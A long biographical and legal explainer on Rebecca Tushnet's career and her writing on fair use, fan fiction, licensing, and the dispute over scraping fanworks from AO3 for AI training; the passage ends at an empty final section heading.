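# Rebecca Tushnet: her career and how she came to the copyright debate over AI

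## Education, clerkships and the route to Harvard Law School

Rebecca Tushnet is an American legal scholar who writes about copyright, trademark and advertising law, and how they limit speech. She is the Frank Stanton Professor of the First Amendment at Harvard Law School. Since 2023, journalists have often asked her about generative AI. She thinks training it on copyrighted works is often lawful, but she doubts that most generative AI is good for society.

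Training an AI model raises a copyright question because it involves processing large numbers of works, and a computer cannot process a novel or a photograph without making a digital copy of it. Copyright gives authors control over copying, adapting and distributing their original works, and over performing or displaying them in public. Copying millions of books without permission therefore looks like infringement unless an exception applies. The most important exception here is fair use, which Tushnet has written about since she was a law student. Her profile page at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's internet research center, lists many press appearances, including a *Harvard Gazette* explainer on writers' claims against OpenAI and a *New York Times* podcast on a lawsuit against the makers of image generators.

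Fair use is the rule, in section 107 of the US Copyright Act, that permits some copying without the owner's permission. There is no safe number of words or seconds. Courts weigh four factors together:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education.
2. The nature of the copied work. Fiction and music get more protection than factual writing.
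3. How much the user took, and how important that part was, compared with the whole work.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the copied work, or on its value. This factor is usually called market harm.

The idea of fair use is much older than the statute. Leval (2015), a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the subject that courts had accepted the need for some such doctrine for nearly 300 years, and that most people came to regard copying for criticism, parody, book reviews or news reporting as probably fair. The statute's four factors do not provide a way to decide a case in which they favor different sides. Much of the modern answer comes from a 1994 Supreme Court opinion by Justice David Souter, for whom Tushnet later worked.

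### Debate, law school and two clerkships

Tushnet earned her A.B. at Harvard in 1995 and debated competitively there. In April 1992, in her first year, she and Fred Karem reached the final of the National Debate Tournament, where they debated whether to overrule Supreme Court decisions recognizing a constitutional right to privacy. They lost to Georgetown after the judges deliberated for an hour and 40 minutes. Harvard's coach told *The Harvard Crimson*, in "Young Debaters Take Second Place," that no first-year woman had reached the final before, and no first-year student of either sex had done so since 1969. Tushnet reached the final again as a senior, with Steven Andrews, and lost to Northwestern. According to the tournament's 1995 results, the pair were top seeds, with seven wins and one loss in the preliminary rounds, and Tushnet placed fifth among individual speakers.

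She received her J.D. in 1998 from Yale Law School, where she was an articles editor of the *Yale Law Journal* and an editor of the *Yale Journal of Law and Feminism*. As a student she published an article on copyright and fan fiction and a 1998 note in the *Yale Law Journal*, "Rules of Engagement". The note may explain why her official Harvard Law School biography, *Rebecca Tushnet*, still ends with the line that she is "also an expert on the law of engagement rings."

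Tushnet then held two clerkships. An American law clerk is usually a recent graduate who works for one judge for about a year. Clerks read the parties' briefs, research the law, write memos recommending what the judge should do, and often help draft opinions. Project DISCO, a technology policy blog, describes a memo that a clerk wrote for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor in the litigation over home video recorders in the 1980s. The clerk summarized the briefs on each side, including those from outside groups, and noted useful points, including that teachers and librarians recorded programs for educational use. O'Connor went against the clerk's advice and voted to hear the case.

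Tushnet clerked in 1998–99 for Edward Becker, chief judge of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, in Philadelphia, and in 1999–2000 for David Souter at the Supreme Court. In *149. David Hackett Souter (1939–2025)*, the law professor Steve Vladeck relays one former clerk's memory of how Souter handled last-minute death row appeals, often late at night. Souter thought them through with his clerks in the room and refused to learn how the other justices had voted until he had made up his own mind. After Souter died in May 2025, Tushnet recalled in Harvard Law School's *Remembering Justice David Souter* (2025) an oral argument at which he asked a lawyer to say more about the "lore" on some topic. People were confused until they realized he was saying "law" in his New England accent.

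Souter wrote two of the Court's major copyright opinions, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* and *MGM v. Grokster*. The Court decided *Campbell* in March 1994, when Tushnet was a Harvard undergraduate, and *Grokster*, a case about file-sharing software, in 2005, when she was already a professor. These dates don't support tracing her views on copyright to her year with Souter, and her story about him concerns his accent, not fair use. *Campbell* matters here because lawyers on both sides of the AI cases have to argue in its terms.

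### *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* and transformative use

In 1989 the rap group 2 Live Crew released "Pretty Woman", a parody of Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman". The group had asked the song's publisher, Acuff-Rose Music, for permission and offered to pay. Acuff-Rose refused, and sued after the record had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies. The trial court ruled for the group, but the appeals court reversed. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc*, the appeals court presumed the parody unfair because it was commercial, held that the group had taken too much by using the "heart" of the original, and presumed market harm.

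In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music*, Souter (1994) wrote for a unanimous Court and rejected those presumptions. His treatment of the first factor has had the most influence. A court should ask whether the new work merely replaces the original or adds something, with a further purpose or a different character. He called a use that adds something in this way "transformative", a word he took from an article Leval published in 1990. The more transformative the use, the less weight a court gives to facts that weigh against fair use, such as the user's profits. The rap version set a lonely man's romantic daydream against crude demands and taunts, and it qualified because a listener could reasonably hear it as a comment on the original.

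Souter distinguished parody from satire. A parody has to borrow from its target to mock it. A satirist who uses a famous song to mock something else could have written a new tune, and so needs a stronger justification for borrowing.

The second factor mattered little. Orbison's song was creative, which put it close to the core of what copyright protects, but parodists nearly always copy well-known creative works, so this fact cannot separate fair parodies from unfair ones. Souter agreed, on the third factor, that the group had copied the heart of the song, its opening line and bass riff. But audiences recognize the target of a parody by its heart, and the group wrote its own lyrics after the first line. He left it to the lower court to decide whether repeating the riff took too much of the music.

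Souter drew a distinction on the fourth factor that lawyers still argue about. A parody can hurt sales of the original by persuading people that the original is silly, as a savage theater review might, or by giving them what they would otherwise have bought from the owner. Only the second counts as market harm. He added that copyright owners have no protected market in licensing criticism of their own work, because few would ever sell such licenses. They do have a protected market in ordinary adaptations, which would include a rap version of "Oh, Pretty Woman" with no parody in it. Neither side had offered evidence about that market, so the Court sent this question back to the lower court too.

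Popular accounts often skip that last step. The Court held only that a commercial parody can be fair use and that the appeals court had been wrong to presume otherwise. *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc. (1994)*, an encyclopedia entry from Middle Tennessee State University, states that the Court ruled that 2 Live Crew did not violate copyright law.

*Campbell* also left open whether a use can be transformative if it changes a work's purpose but not its content. 2 Live Crew changed both the content and the purpose of the song, while a search engine that copies whole web pages to index them changes only the purpose. Tushnet took up the question two decades after the decision in *Content, Purpose, or Both?* (2015). She answered critics who think that a transformative "purpose" is not a legitimate category, and predicted that broad understandings of transformation were here to stay. The question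 bears directly on AI because developers also copy whole works unaltered, so if training is transformative, it must be because of its purpose.

The prediction has held up fairly well, with the large qualification that purpose now counts for more and new expression for less. Carroll and Jaszi, in *Campbell at 30*, count two recent Supreme Court decisions as endorsements of the *Campbell* standard. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Court found that Google had made fair use of part of the Java programming interface in its Android phone software. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the foundation lost on the first fair use factor. It had licensed to a magazine a portrait of the musician Prince that Warhol had made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court held that this use shared the photograph's purpose of illustrating magazine stories about Prince, and that a new meaning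 or message was not enough to outweigh this.

### Practice, teaching and the Stanton chair

After her Supreme Court clerkship, Tushnet practiced intellectual property law for two years in the Washington office of Debevoise & Plimpton. According to the CV she kept while at Georgetown, she was an assistant professor at New York University from 2002 to 2005 and spent the last of those years as a visitor at Georgetown. Harvard therefore dates her time at Georgetown from 2004, although she didn't join the permanent faculty there until 2005. She became a full professor at Georgetown in 2007 and visited the University of Chicago in the fall of 2012. During the Georgetown years she also wrote 43(B)log, her blog on intellectual property and advertising law, and helped found the Organization for Transformative Works, a nonprofit that supports and defends fan writing and art.

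Harvard announced Tushnet's appointment in November 2016, and she started in July 2017. Martha Minow, then the law school's dean, explained the choice by saying that Tushnet's scholarship addresses "how law shapes what can be said", according to Harvard Law School. Minow gave as examples Tushnet's efforts to protect fan fiction and her work on false advertising.

Harvard Law School called Tushnet its "inaugural" Frank Stanton Professor, but Harvard's Kennedy School of Government already had a chair of the same name. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer had held that chair since 1990, the University of Virginia (2008) noted when it hired him. Frank Stanton was president of the broadcaster CBS for many years. He once defied a congressional subpoena for his journalists' programming and scripts, according to a WashU article about a law clinic that his foundation supports.

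Tushnet's chair is in the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech and of the press, but her courses at Harvard have mostly been in copyright, trademark and advertising law. These fields also raise questions about free speech, because in each of them a court can order someone to stop printing, showing or saying something. Tushnet studies when it should. In February 2020 she testified to a Senate subcommittee about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law that governs, among other things, how websites respond to copyright complaints.

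Her other Harvard post is at the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Harvard Law School calls her "Faculty Co-Director" and the center's own profile calls her "Director", but these are almost certainly the same job. The Harvard Crimson's *Ruth Okediji to Join Law School Faculty, Berkman Klein Center* reported in April 2017 that the center had appointed Tushnet and two other professors as co-directors. The center's current directory, *People*, lists some of her faculty colleagues as "Director" and others as "Faculty Co-Director". None of them runs the center from day to day. In a letter looking ahead to 2026, Alex Pascal signs as executive director and describes himself as leading the center.

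Tushnet also does legal work outside the university, some of it relevant to her views on AI. In Harvard Law School's *Faculty Disclosures* (2025), she reports having been counsel to the Organization for Transformative Works since January 2007, and counsel to Alphabet, Google's parent company, on amicus briefs since January 2024. (An amicus brief comes from someone who is not a party to a case and wants to advise the court.) The form does not identify the Alphabet cases or indicate whether that work is paid. Alphabet trains AI models and has an obvious interest in a broad reading of fair use. But her position on copying cannot have come from her work for Alphabet, because her article on fan fiction appeared in 1997, the year before Google became a company.

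## Her writing on copying, free speech and licensing

In *Legal Fictions* (1997), an article on fan fiction that she published as a law student, Tushnet asked when play becomes copyright infringement. Her example is a girl who makes outfits for her Barbie dolls and acts out stories with them in her front yard, where passers-by can see. Tushnet asked whether the girl would break the law by writing the stories down, e-mailing them to a Barbie mailing list, or posting them on her web page with a picture of the doll. The play stays much the same at each step, but the audience grows. Tushnet wrote that copyright had long been a concern mainly for corporations and that the web was bringing it into ordinary life.

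The web also made fans easy to police, as she explained in a passage quoted in the *Legal Fictions* entry on Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture. Most fan writers had limited means and no legal training. They depended on internet providers, which feared liability themselves and would close an account after an informal complaint. A copyright owner could therefore get a story removed without persuading a judge that it infringed.

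Tushnet concluded that most fan fiction, particularly on the internet, was fair use because fans add something to the show or book they borrow from and don't take its customers. For evidence of what fans add, she relied on *Textual Poachers*, a sympathetic study of media fans by the scholar Henry Jenkins. She recalled in *I'm a Lawyer, Not an Ethnographer, Jim* (2014) that Jenkins gave lawyers a way to explain that fans engage critically with works they love. They write stories to fill the gaps and fix the flaws they see in a series. Fans maintain that their stories don't harm official sales and may even help by keeping people loyal to the original.

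That last claim is plausible, but it comes from the fans, and it wouldn't settle the matter even if true. A studio can't film a novel without permission just because the film would sell more copies of the book. The best argument against *Legal Fictions* is that a new adventure for Captain Kirk looks a lot like a sequel, and the right to make sequels belongs to the copyright owner. Courts in the late 1990s ruled against a book of *Seinfeld* trivia and an account of the O.J. Simpson trial in the style of Dr. Seuss. Both were commercial books, though, and Tushnet was defending stories that fans gave away.

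The most helpful later precedent for fans also concerned a commercial book, Alice Randall's novel *The Wind Done Gone*, which a federal appeals court held in 2001 was likely to be fair use. Randall retold *Gone with the Wind* from the viewpoint of a new character, the daughter of a slave and a master, and attacked the racism of the original. In a 2007 book chapter, *Copyright Law, Fan Practices, and the Rights of the Author*, Tushnet observed that courts tend to protect a new work when it brings out something half-hidden in the old one. Randall made Ashley Wilkes gay, and the court pointed out that Margaret Mitchell had called the Wilkes family "queer". Much fan fiction works this way, though a story that only adds an episode fits the pattern less easily. No comparable fan case had reached court by then, so Tushnet's conclusion about fan fiction was still a prediction.

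### The case for plain copying

Tushnet thought the Randall decision, which many scholars saw as a model for reconciling copyright with free speech, left too much out. In *Copy This Essay*, published in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2004, she defended people who copy without adding anything.

Tushnet's argument starts from the fact that copyright restrains speech. A court can stop someone from printing or performing a work, and can order infringing copies destroyed. The usual defense, which scholars worked out in the 1970s, is that copyright pays for speech that might otherwise not exist. Tushnet accepts this up to a point, but copyright had expanded greatly. It originally lasted 14 years, with one renewal for owners who applied. By 2004 it arose automatically and lasted for the author's life plus 70 years. It also affected ordinary people, who now had machines that could copy.

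The Supreme Court faced the conflict between copyright and free speech in *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), a challenge to a 20-year extension of copyright terms. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg answered that copyright law itself protects speech through fair use and the rule that nobody can own facts or ideas. This answer relies heavily on fair use, which Tushnet argues had become too narrow to protect speech adequately. Courts increasingly expected a fair use to be transformative, and they tended to look for criticism. A critic whom a copyright owner wants to silence resembles the political dissenter whom the First Amendment traditionally protects.

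Everyone who copies without transforming the work loses out. A student who photocopies an article doesn't transform it. She may later write a brilliant reply that qualifies as fair use, but the photocopy now looks like something she should pay for. Yet the statute's examples of fair use include teaching, scholarship and research, and even "multiple copies for classroom use". Tushnet noticed that the court in the Randall case left those words out when it quoted the passage.

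She also argued that Microsoft and other large copyright owners had sided with Randall because they had little to lose by protecting critics, since nobody would publish a critical version of Microsoft Word. In her view, they also stood to gain if courts treated everyone else who copies as a pirate.

Tushnet argues that plain copying gives people access to works they couldn't otherwise get. *Who Built America?*, a history CD-ROM for students, substituted federal government and public domain material for many important sources because it couldn't afford the fees. As a result, Tushnet writes, the series overemphasizes the government's part in Depression-era life. Copying also helps people to persuade. Martin Luther King Jr. had used much of the language of "I Have a Dream" before, and some of it came from other preachers. Huge numbers of people in the audience had never heard him, and for them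 the speech's power didn't depend on its being new. Citizens who wrote to Congress about the Iran-Contra affair enclosed whole newspaper articles, with underlining and exclamation points, because professional writers had put the point better than they could.

Sometimes people need to copy a text's exact words. One splinter church copied a religious text that its members believed to be the true words of God. The parent church had disavowed the text but still owned the copyright, and it won a court order to stop the copying.

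In *Eldred*, Ginsburg wrote that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to people who make "other people's speeches". Tushnet calls this false as a matter of doctrine. The *New York Times* had a right to print the Pentagon Papers, the government's secret history of the Vietnam War, even though it didn't write them.

The law professor David McGowan took the opposite view that year, arguing that copyright does little harm to people who can't copy, because they remain free to publish whatever they wrote themselves. Tushnet replied that McGowan's own article relies on a 142-word quotation from Justice Louis Brandeis and would be worth less without it. This is a fair point about the value of the right words. But federal judicial opinions have no copyright, so the quotation doesn't show that copyright stops anyone from making an argument, and the splinter church is much better evidence of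 that.

Tushnet accepts some limits on copying. She sees nothing wrong, for example, with stopping well-off law professors from downloading the latest Eminem album. She says she has no solution to the conflict, but her most practical suggestion is that courts should have several models of fair use, including the scholar at the photocopier and the fan in the chat room as well as Randall.

The essay complicates any defense of AI that relies on transformation alone. Such a defense has to rest on the purpose of the copying. Developers can cite cases about search engines, but in 2004 Tushnet doubted the reasoning in one of them, which held that a search engine's thumbnail pictures were transformative. She agreed that a new context can change what a picture means, but the pictures themselves hadn't changed, and she thought courts were straining to find transformation wherever they wanted the defendant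 to win. She defended transformative purpose 11 years later.

A rule that protects only transformative copying could also favor a company that copies a million books to train a model over a student who copies one chapter to read it. That is close to the result Tushnet warned against. But a developer can't simply borrow her argument for plain copying, because the copiers she defends want to read, persuade or belong to something, and a training copy usually reaches no reader. A developer could appeal to research, which she counts among the traditional fair uses, but would then have to explain why building a commercial product is research.

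### Licensing and the circularity problem

The student's photocopy looks unfair partly because someone is willing to sell her permission to copy. Some scholars explain fair use as a remedy for market failure, allowing a use when finding the owner and agreeing on a price would cost more than the use is worth. If that is all fair use does, it should shrink as licensing gets easier.

In 2004 Tushnet considered a compulsory license that would let anyone copy anything for a set payment. Copyright owners could not refuse permission, which would remove one threat to speech. But people would have to pay for uses that had always been free, such as quoting from a book, and the poor would be able to say less than the rich. She asked why such a system should charge for quotation but not for discussion or inspiration.

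She was less worried about voluntary licenses for transformative uses, because she thought a market in them was unlikely to develop. She saw strong evidence for this in the fact that collecting agencies sold bulk licenses for photocopies and recordings of songs, but none had tried to license new works made from old ones across a whole industry.

In *All of This Has Happened Before and All of This Will Happen Again* (2014), Tushnet examined new kinds of licensing that had begun to develop at YouTube, Amazon and Getty Images. YouTube's Content ID system finds copyrighted material in the videos that users upload, and the owner can leave a video up and collect the advertising money. Amazon's Kindle Worlds let fans sell stories set in certain fictional worlds, under the owners' rules. Getty let websites embed millions of its photographs for free. Earlier bulk licenses had mostly covered straight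 copies, for a fee. The new ones often covered adaptations and often cost nothing, and some gave users a chance to profit, as the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2014) noted when it announced her talk on the subject.

Tushnet argues that licensing can never replace transformative fair use, even when licenses are free and easy to get, because permission changes what people say and the communities in which they say it. Kindle Worlds, for example, prohibited explicit sex, a staple of fan fiction. An owner who can set that rule can also exclude a story that makes the owner's hero a villain. And once permission is cheap and easy to get, owners can argue that anyone who goes without it is behaving unfairly.

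That argument can be circular. Suppose a critic quotes a page of a novel, and the publisher would have charged $100 for permission. The publisher says it has lost $100, so the fourth fair use factor, market harm, counts against the critic. But the critic owed the $100 only if the quotation was not fair use, which is what the court is trying to decide. If any fee an owner could charge counts as harm, the fourth factor weighs against every unlicensed use.

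Tushnet had touched on the problem in a footnote to the 2004 essay, remarking that an owner's request for payment is itself evidence of some potential market. In the 2014 article, she answers that an owner's mere desire to extract value from a market should not affect the scope of fair use. She thinks this is especially clear when the owner wants third parties, such as YouTube's advertisers, to pay instead of the people taking the license.

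Courts know about this circularity, and the best-known attempt to avoid it is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), decided by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, in New York. Publishers sued the oil company Texaco because its scientists photocopied journal articles and kept them in their files. Leval, then a trial judge, had ruled against Texaco, and the appeals court agreed. It counted the publishers' lost license fees because companies could already buy permission through the Copyright Clearance Center, which sells photocopying licenses for many publishers. The majority accepted that the fourth factor would always favor the owner if courts counted every possible fee, so it counted only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented. He thought the argument was still circular, because a full market in these licenses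 would develop only if courts first held that the copying was unfair.

The majority has a good case. The publishers had a working licensing system that other companies were paying to use, so they hadn't invented a fee for the lawsuit. A rule that ignored this income would punish owners for making permission easy to buy. Defenders of fair use can also underplay the advantages of licenses, which cost much less than a lawsuit, make clear what users are allowed to do, and bring in money for authors and publishers. The circularity objection is very strong against a fee that an owner has only imagined, but weaker against one that similar users already pay.

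It doesn't disappear, because a market can become traditional even if no one owed payment. In the 2004 essay, Tushnet described publishers who insist on permission for tiny quotations because they would rather pay than risk a fair use defense. Stephen King's novel *Christine* came with 46 permissions for song lyrics, some only a line or two long. If courts treat habits like this as proof of a market, copyright owners gradually gain rights because users were cautious.

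*Texaco* and the 2014 article conflict less than they seem to, because the court was dealing with plain photocopies and Tushnet with transformative uses, and *Campbell* had already said that owners have no protected market in licensing criticism. *Texaco* conflicts more sharply with her 2004 essay, because she wanted fair use to cover photocopying by scholars. In the AI cases, the two sides disagree about whether a license to train a model is more like permission to photocopy or permission to criticize.

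### 43(B)log and her work on advertising

Tushnet comments on new cases and scholarship on her blog, 43(B)log. The name is a pun on section 43 of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. Section 43(a) lets a business sue a competitor for false advertising, one of the blog's main subjects. The *ABA Journal*, the American Bar Association's magazine, has included 43(B)log in the Blawg 100, its list of the best legal blogs.

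Many of Tushnet's posts are notes on court decisions or reports from academic conferences. Others announce her own work, such as the abstract of her licensing article, which she posted in February 2015. In the conference reports, including those on AI panels, she writes down what each speaker says, almost in note form, and adds her own comments in brackets. A sentence outside the brackets is usually a speaker's view, so it would be a mistake to quote it as hers. H2O's *Stanford Law 769* (2015), the online casebook for a Stanford copyright course, includes her report on a keynote that Leval gave at a conference about *Campbell*.

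Much of Tushnet's scholarship is on advertising and trademark law. She wrote a casebook on advertising law with the law professor Eric Goldman. In "Gone in 60 Milliseconds" (2008), she criticized the use of cognitive science to justify protecting famous brands against uses that confuse nobody.

This work also informs her view of when authors are owed credit. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court held that trademark law didn't require a video company to credit the makers of old footage whose copyright had expired. Justice Antonin Scalia worried that companies would otherwise have to trace every work back through endless sources. In her 2007 chapter, Tushnet pointed out that Scalia had himself borrowed from Dastar's briefs without saying so, and that nobody minded, because readers don't expect judges to credit briefs. She would apply the test that courts use for advertisements,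 which is whether the missing information would have changed anyone's decision. Readers of a fan's *Star Trek* story know that the fan didn't invent Captain Kirk, so leaving out the credit misleads no one. But if a fan passes off another person's sentences as their own, fan communities treat it as one of the worst offenses and usually expose it in public.

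## Defending fan writers and the question of AI scraping

Fan writers had their own rules about credit, but in the mid-2000s they didn't control the websites that held their stories. In 2007 the blogging site LiveJournal suspended hundreds of accounts, including some that belonged to fans, in an episode fans call Strikethrough. That year Tushnet and other fans founded the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW). She explained in Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025) that fans needed a noncommercial space devoted to their interests as creators. The OTW opened one in 2009, the Archive of Our Own (AO3).

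AO3 is free to use and carries no advertising. Volunteers run it, though the OTW has announced plans to hire a few full-time staff. It held nearly five million works in November 2019, the year it won a Hugo Award, according to Fordham IPLJ's *The Organization for Transformative Works and the Legal Fight for Fandom* (2019). By April 2026 it held over seventeen million, according to Tushnet's own talk at a Berkeley copyright symposium, recorded on her blog in *Panel 6* (2026). The OTW also runs Fanlore and a peer-reviewed journal, *Transformative Works and Cultures*, and preserves older fan archives when their sites close.

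Tushnet co-chairs the OTW's legal committee, which files amicus briefs and comments on proposed policy. She said at Berkeley that one of the founders' aims was to give fans a voice as creators wherever officials discuss the law. Some of the committee's work has little to do with fan fiction. AO3's *Spotlight on Legal Issues* (February 2025) reported that she had submitted an amicus brief defending the comedian Jimmy Kimmel's right to make fun of George Santos, a former congressman.

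### The exemption for fan videos

One of the OTW's longest-running legal projects concerns vidders, fans who cut clips from films and television and set them to music. Studios encrypt the discs and streams they sell, and section 1201 of the copyright statute bars people from breaking that encryption. This prohibition is separate from the one on infringement, so a vidder can break the law by ripping a disc even if the finished video is fair use.

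Congress let the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grant exemptions every three years for otherwise lawful uses that section 1201 hinders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, first requested an exemption for noncommercial remix videos, and the OTW supported it. They had to show that such videos were regularly fair use and that section 1201 got in the way of making them. The second point was open to challenge because a fan can record the screen without breaking the encryption. Vidders replied that they needed better picture quality than screen recording gave them.

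In 2010 the Librarian of Congress allowed vidders to take short clips from DVDs for criticism or comment. Later rules added streaming video and Blu-ray. Among other conditions, vidders must reasonably believe that screen capture and other lawful methods can't produce the quality the video needs.

Tushnet complained at Berkeley that the Copyright Office sees its job as narrowing each request as much as possible. But Shira Perlmutter, who became head of the Office in 2020, told a Stanford conference that the process was flexible and based on fair use, according to notes by Tushnet (2026). The video exemption partly supports both views, since the OTW won it with evidence about fair use but needed several rounds to cover the formats people actually watch.

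Each exemption lasts three years, so the Organization for Transformative Works (OTW) has to keep petitioning for renewal. The U.S. Copyright Office has made this easier with a streamlined procedure for existing exemptions. The OTW petitioned again for the cycle that ends in 2027, with Tushnet as its named representative. On October 28, 2026, the Office announced that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). If the Librarian of Congress agrees, vidders will have their exemption until October 2030.

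### Fair use or tolerated infringement?

The exemption covers only the ripping. Whether the fanwork itself is lawful still depends on fair use. AO3 tells its users without qualification that fair use "makes fanworks legal", but no court has ruled that broadly.

Skeptics call fanworks tolerated infringement. In their view, a story about Kirk and Spock is an unlicensed sequel that the copyright owner tolerates because a lawsuit would cost more than it could recover and would anger loyal customers. If they are right, fans depend on the studios' restraint, and a studio could decide to sue at any time.

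Tushnet answered this view in her Berkeley talk. She said that, at best, it shows that the formal law covers far too much. Most of the owners who tolerate fanworks are large conglomerates, and even individual authors who say they oppose fanworks haven't sued over noncommercial ones. She also pointed to statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss and which can reach $150,000 per work. She argued that a harm that justifies such a sum ought to be more than an annoyance. She thinks the law should recognize when ordinary people do something acceptable or even good, and that fair use allows it to.

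The lack of lawsuits is weak evidence, because authors might hold back either for fear of losing or because suing an unpaid fan is expensive and looks bad. The point about damages is a good criticism of the statute, but courts still have to apply it. Her stronger argument is still the one she began in "Legal Fictions", that an unpaid story adds something new and seldom replaces a sale. That argument probably covers most fan fiction, but it is weaker for a long, straightforward sequel to a living author's novel, even a free one.

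In answer to a question after the talk, Tushnet said the *Warhol* decision helps fans a little, because it requires courts to judge each use separately. Posting a story for free can be fair use even if selling it would not be. She also said that fans own the copyright in their fair use fanworks and can try to stop others from exploiting them commercially.

Tushnet spent most of the talk explaining why noncommercial fanworks deserve protection. They include stories of exactly 100 words and stories of a million words, both of which have little commercial market. She borrowed the phrase "innovation wetlands" from Andrew Torrance and Eric von Hippel, who study innovation by individuals. It refers to largely noncommercial spaces that lawmakers can easily destroy when they write rules for big companies and forget everyone else. She said fans' inventions also spread to the commercial world, and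 that publishers have adopted AO3's style of tagging. Another fan invention she cited was the "omegaverse", a family of plots about humans with certain animal traits.

### The dispute over scraping

The omegaverse also helped fans discover that AI developers had been copying their work. In 2023 they found that a writing tool built on OpenAI's GPT-3 could use omegaverse terms, according to Allard School of Law's *AO3 vs AI*. Those terms rarely appear outside fan communities, so the most likely explanation was that the training data included fan fiction. Fan fiction usually enters training data through Common Crawl, a huge public collection of copied web pages that many AI developers use. In December 2022, after learning that the collection included AO3, the OTW added code to ask Common Crawl not to copy the site again.

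Betsy Rosenblatt, a law professor who then chaired the OTW's legal committee, presented the organization's views at the Copyright Office's public session on AI and literary works on April 19, 2023. Her remarks shouldn't be read as Tushnet's. According to the transcript, *Copyright and AI Literary Works Session* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2023), Rosenblatt asked the Office to treat three questions separately: whether scraping for training infringes, who is responsible when an output closely resembles an existing work, and who owns what an AI helps to make. On scraping, she said that precedent pointed to fair use in many cases, or to no copyright issue where a model doesn't store works in recoverable form. Terry Hart, speaking for book publishers, objected that training on text involves copying at some point.

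Rosenblatt then said that fans disliked not being asked, having no way to opt out and getting no credit, especially if a model could produce stories like theirs. They weren't much concerned with payment. Some had told the OTW that their stories might not be worth writing if companies were going to scrape them. Others were enthusiastic about generative AI, and some disabled fans depended on it to create and enjoy fanworks. She also warned against limiting training to works whose copyright has expired, because models would then learn outdated ideas and biases.

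That balance disappeared a few weeks later, when the OTW publicized part of an interview with Rosenblatt. In a passage quoted by Unwinnable, she said she was excited that "AIs are reading fan fiction now". The excerpt set off a dispute among fans, according to Futurism's *Is the internet ready for AI-generated fan fiction?*. A petition, *Writers' Call for OTW and Ao3 Transparency, Clarity, and Stance on A.I*, asked the OTW to disclose any scraping and to make sure Rosenblatt's professional work didn't conflict with her position there.

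The OTW set out its policy that May in *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*. The organization limits how quickly anyone can download from AO3 and watches for abuse, but it doesn't try to block all scraping, because search engines and people making backups use the same methods. It cannot remove stories from existing datasets. Worried writers can restrict their work to registered users. The OTW also allowed AI-generated fanworks on AO3, reasoning that its purpose is to preserve every kind of fanwork, not just the best or most popular.

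Many of the fans who commented were furious, and Futurism reported that writers were threatening to remove their stories from AO3 because it would not prohibit AI-generated ones. They argued that a computer can't be a fan, so what it generates can't be a fanwork. Some wanted AI companies to get permission first, since an opt-out leaves all the work to the writer and does nothing for fans who have died or never heard of the scraping. Others defended the OTW and pointed out that judging something to be fair use under the law doesn't mean endorsing it morally.

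The OTW had written that its legal committee believed users should be able to opt out and had told the Copyright Office so. In a *Comment on AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, a fan called this "a gross misrepresentation" of what Rosenblatt had said. The criticism is mostly fair as an account of the April session. Rosenblatt had reported that some fans wanted to opt out and had asked the Office to consider when and how far that was feasible, which falls short of endorsing an opt-out. When the Office later invited written comments, AO3 (2023) explained the questions and encouraged fans to send in their own answers.

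The OTW's critics had a better case on scraping than on banning AI-generated stories. In an update to the petition, iskendaris kebab (2023) said the petitioners wanted only a rule against AI-generated works, not detection software or a way to report suspects. That is reasonable, since sites have many rules they can't fully enforce. But a ban would give people a reason to stop labeling AI-generated stories, and readers who want to avoid them rely on those labels. Another argument against policing comes from Tushnet, who told Columbia News Service that detectors may wrongly flag translated fanworks and writing by people whose first language isn't English. As of September 2025, AO3 had no plans for a ban.

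A much larger scrape came to light in April 2025. A user called nyuuzyou posted the full text of about 12.6 million AO3 works to Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou* reports that the scrape took works that anyone could read without logging in, so the OTW's advice about restricting access would have protected writers who followed it, though they would have lost readers. According to the writing-software company Ellipsus, AO3 sent a takedown notice and Hugging Face initially complied. Nyuuzyou contested the notices and uploaded the data elsewhere, including to a personal site in Russia.

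A defender of the dataset argued that the OTW had no right to send takedown notices because it doesn't own the stories, and that the dataset was fair use. The first argument has some force, because a notice has to come from the copyright owner or someone acting for the owner. The second is much weaker, because anyone could download complete stories from the dataset and read them. Even someone who thinks training AI is fair use can therefore consistently object to the dataset.

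Fans who object to scraping also use other people's work without asking. They usually defend this by saying that they do it openly and for free. According to The Verge's *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, fan writers' most important unwritten rules include never charging for a story and never stealing another person's. Not charging distinguishes them from a company that sells access to a model, and it counts under the first fair use factor. It isn't decisive, since 2 Live Crew's parody could qualify as fair use even though the group sold it.

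At Berkeley, moderator Jennifer Urban asked Tushnet how payment for AI training fit into this. Tushnet called it "incommensurable" with what fan authors do. She compared it to having someone over for dinner and then being offered money for the meal. Restaurants aren't immoral, she said, but that wasn't the relationship she wanted with her guest.

The comparison explains why a royalty check might not satisfy a fan writer, and may even insult one, but it doesn't settle whether a developer needed permission. A host who would never charge a friend may still object when a stranger takes the leftovers and sells them. *New currents*, an article in the OTW's journal, similarly complains that AI companies had taken fanworks away from their intended audience without permission. Tushnet concluded in her talk that blanket licenses fit badly with people who don't want money or any part in the commercial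 system. Credit might matter more to many of them, but US copyright law gives writers almost no right to it.

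## Her case that AI training can be fair use, and the case against it

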